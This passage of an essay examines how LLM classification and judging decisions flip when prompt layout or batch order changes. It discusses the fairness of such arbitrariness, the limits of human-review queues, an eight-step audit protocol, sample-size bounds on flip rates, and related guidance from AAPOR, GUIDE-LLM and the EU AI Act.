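Labels were more stable in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Gemma 4 kept the same decision for 95% of randomly chosen posts, and Qwen 3.5 for 96%, as the moderation policy in the prompt became more detailed. This test changed the prompt's content rather than its layout, and some decisions should change when the policy is more detailed. The figures are encouraging, but most random posts are probably harmless and easy to classify. If a model flags only 6% of posts, changed decisions on 4% of posts could affect most of its flags.

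*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes prompts that had statistically comparable overall scores but produced different predictions for the same inputs. The conflicts occurred in important categories, including harm and "jailbreak" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, including whether those answers are safe. In Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, eight models choosing between two responses picked the second about 61% of the time. With one style of answer label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. Some models changed their classification of ambiguous items every time Padolsey altered the prompt template or the order of the categories. The essay doesn't give the number of items, so readers can't tell how common such failures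 are.

### The argument from arbitrariness

Suppose two readers post the same borderline comment on the same day, and the newspaper's model classifies the two comments in different batches. The model labels one as hate speech, and the software closes that reader's account, while the other comment stays up. If the reader who lost the account asked why, the newspaper would have to say that the decision depended partly on the order of the 24 other people's comments in the batch.

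The argument that this is unfair has four steps:

1. A decision about a person should depend only on the facts of the case and the rules that apply to it.
2. The order of a prompt is neither.
3. For some people, a different order would have changed the decision.
4. The decisions about those people therefore depend on something that should not matter.

High average accuracy limits the number of people affected, but it does not refute any of these steps. Two layouts that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of cases, which could still be 2,000 people among 100,000 decisions.

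Priest cites Creel and Hellman, who argue that arbitrariness matters morally in itself, especially when one system decides many cases. An applicant whom one bank rejects for a bad reason can try another, but that helps little if every bank uses the same model and prompt.

The argument is stronger for some layout changes than for others. With one comment per prompt and a fixed codebook, identical comments get identical labels, apart from numerical noise. The order of the codebook is then like an arbitrary filing deadline. A different order would have disadvantaged different people, but the same order applies to everyone. This defence doesn't work for batches, because two identical comments can get different labels on the same day.

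Human decisions vary too, and tests of human annotators have also found order effects. A model's stability should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide, and how much they vary depends on the task. In the triage study, three clinicians agreed closely with the correct levels, so human inconsistency is a weak excuse for an unstable model there. It is a better excuse when classifying hate speech, on which people often disagree. Human moderators also have different quirks, so an appeal to a second moderator offers a new chance of a different decision, which a second run of the same prompt may not.

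If the layout can change the score, two equally good applicants can end up on different sides of a threshold. Every threshold separates cases that barely differ, such as an applicant with 59 points who fails and one with 60 who passes, but normally the applicant with 59 fails wherever the name is on the list. Moving the threshold doesn't help much. When Priest adjusted Jev's threshold so that it paid slightly more or slightly fewer complaints, different versions still disagreed in 3.0% to 3.5% of cases. The fact that thresholds separate similar cases excuses some flips among close calls, but not the flips among confident labels in Xie and Alanwar's batches.

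### Sending unstable items to a person

The most practical option is for the system to pass unstable items to a person and decide only the rest. Whether this works depends on how many items are unstable.

In Priest's test, GPT-5-mini gave mixed decisions on 22.9% of complaints, and reviewers would have to read all of them. That is twice as many complaints as the system pays. For harm and grading, Xie and Alanwar found mixed decisions on about a quarter to a half of all items over only six batches. If the newspaper receives 2,000 comments a day and 5% get mixed decisions, the editors have 100 to read, which they could manage. At 25% they would have 500, and at 50% they would have 1,000, so the model would save them only half of the work.

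The system also has to find the unstable items. Comparing two random versions would detect only about a quarter of the complaints with mixed decisions (3.8% of 14.6% for GPT-4o mini, and 6.3% of 22.9% for GPT-5-mini). The queue would look short because it would be missing most of the unstable cases. Finding more of them requires running every item more times, which reduces the savings from automation.

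Stability tests miss errors that a model makes consistently. When Ba and colleagues ranked the verdicts of model judges by risk, 6.2% to 23.8% of those in the lower-risk half were wrong, depending on the test set. If people had corrected every error in the riskier half, between 14% and 38% of all errors would have remained. These were general tests of model judges, so the figures for a medical or legal task could be quite different.

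A smaller sample is enough to estimate the error rate. Reiter and colleagues cite work by Merlo and others on judging the relevance of search results, in which human reviewers had to check 6% to 16% of a model's labels. But that method measures the quality of the labels under one fixed prompt, so it doesn't identify the people whose labels would change under another.

A review queue can also treat groups unequally. Priest cites research in which leaving uncertain cases undecided increased disparities between groups. In the complaints test, Priest referred the 20% of cases where Jev's classifications were least certain and detected no difference between writing styles, though one may still exist.

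### An audit protocol

The following steps would suit the newspaper, or anyone with more at stake.

1. Fix the intended answer space. Write down the permitted labels, the decision that follows from each, and any items for which the codebook allows more than one label. Also decide which parts may move. A thread of replies, for example, has to stay in order.
2. Choose the items, the layouts and the highest acceptable flip rate before seeing any results. Include the layout in current use, and draw the others at random from those that someone might reasonably choose. Priest committed the hypotheses to version control before the data existed, then tested the main ones once on new complaints.
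3. Measure the noise floor by running the current prompt at least three times without changes. Use the same service and settings as in normal operation.
4. Change one factor at a time, then several together. With two positions for the codebook, two orders of the questions and two orders of the comments, there are eight combinations. Single changes show which factor matters. The combinations show whether two changes that are harmless separately cause trouble together.
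5. Count invalid answers separately for each layout, and report the lowest and highest flip rates that they allow.
6. Include some changes that *should* alter the label. Priest had a model edit each of 200 complaints in two ways. One version added a documented bank error, and the other recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o mini's payment rate was 91.5 percentage points higher for the versions with the bank error. A classifier that always returns the same label would fail this step.
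7. Report flips in each direction for every class and every affected group. Averages can hide them. In Priest's test, no two groups of writing styles differed by more than 0.5 points in their payment rates, although up to 6.3% of pairs of versions got different decisions.
8. Keep the test items, and repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the software around them.

If the flip rate is too high, the newspaper can try one of the remedies, such as separate prompts, and then repeat the audit on new comments. If it reused the old comments, it might choose a prompt that happens to suit them.

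### How many items to test

Suppose the newspaper tests 200 comments under two layouts and none of them flips. If the true flip rate is p and the comments are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

A model that shows no flips in 200 items could still have a true flip rate as high as about 1.5%. With zero flips in N items, this upper limit is approximately 3/N. The Wilson interval ends at 1.9% because it is two-sided and uses an approximation. For a public authority that makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1.5% is 1,500 people.

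| Items tested, none flipped | Highest compatible flip rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single flip among the 200 comments raises the limit to 2.35%.

The first row matters when the newspaper reports flips by class. If a tenth of its 200 comments are hate speech, it has tested only 20 hateful comments, and even if none of them flip, the true flip rate for hate speech could still be one in seven. To test 200 hateful comments, it needs either 2,000 comments with the usual mix or a sample that deliberately includes more hate speech. The same applies to each group of readers it wants to examine separately.

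If the comments share prompts, they are not independent, and the true limit can be much higher. The limit also doesn't apply to layouts that the newspaper didn't try.

### Official and professional guidance

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published a task force report in May 2026. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* sets out four criteria for anyone who uses generative AI in such research:

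| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Validity | Does the tool perform the intended task, and not one that only looks similar? |
| Performance | How well does it perform that task? |
| Sensitivity | Do the results change when the prompt, the data or the model changes slightly? |
| Reliability | Are the results consistent when the same process runs again? |

Layout tests belong under sensitivity, and the noise floor belongs under reliability. AAPOR sets no universal performance thresholds, but it tells researchers to set their own before they use a tool. It also advises them to periodically rerun a fixed reference set, because a provider may change the model.

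The four criteria are not equally strict. AAPOR says researchers should not use a tool in substantive analyses until it meets the criteria of validity and performance. If results are highly sensitive to small changes, AAPOR asks only that researchers interpret them cautiously, though it adds that the task itself may be invalid. For high-risk uses, it suggests more comprehensive human review.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a reporting checklist for studies in the behavioural and social sciences. Its 14 core items cover the exact model and prompt, settings such as temperature and the number of runs, human validation, and the handling of unusable outputs. The checklist warns that even the order of the examples in a prompt can substantially affect the output. But none of the core items requires a stability test, and comparing different prompts or models is optional,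 so a researcher could complete all 14 after running one prompt once.

The European Union's AI Act places special legal duties on "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. Software that grades an entrance exam is therefore more likely to count as high-risk than a newspaper's comment filter.

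*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Their instructions must also declare their accuracy. A label that changes with the order of a batch could plausibly count as an inconsistency, but the article sets no maximum flip rate and does not mention prompt layout.

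Technical standards may fill this gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider who complies with harmonised standards counts as meeting the Act's requirements. Those standards were still in development when the paper appeared. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the dates from which these duties apply:

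| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems connected with regulated products, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep using an older classifier for years without having to meet the robustness rule.
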